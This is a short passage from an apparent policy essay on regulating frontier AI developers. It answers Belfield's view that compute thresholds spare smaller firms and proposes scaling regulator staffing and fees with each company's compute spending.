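Belfield replies that the companies able to train frontier models are among the richest in the world, so a threshold based on computing power spares everyone else. This is true of a high threshold, but a newcomer would face the whole cost as soon as it crossed the threshold. A regulator could instead start with two or three officials at such a company and add more as its models became more dangerous. It could also charge fees in proportion to each company's spending on computing power.
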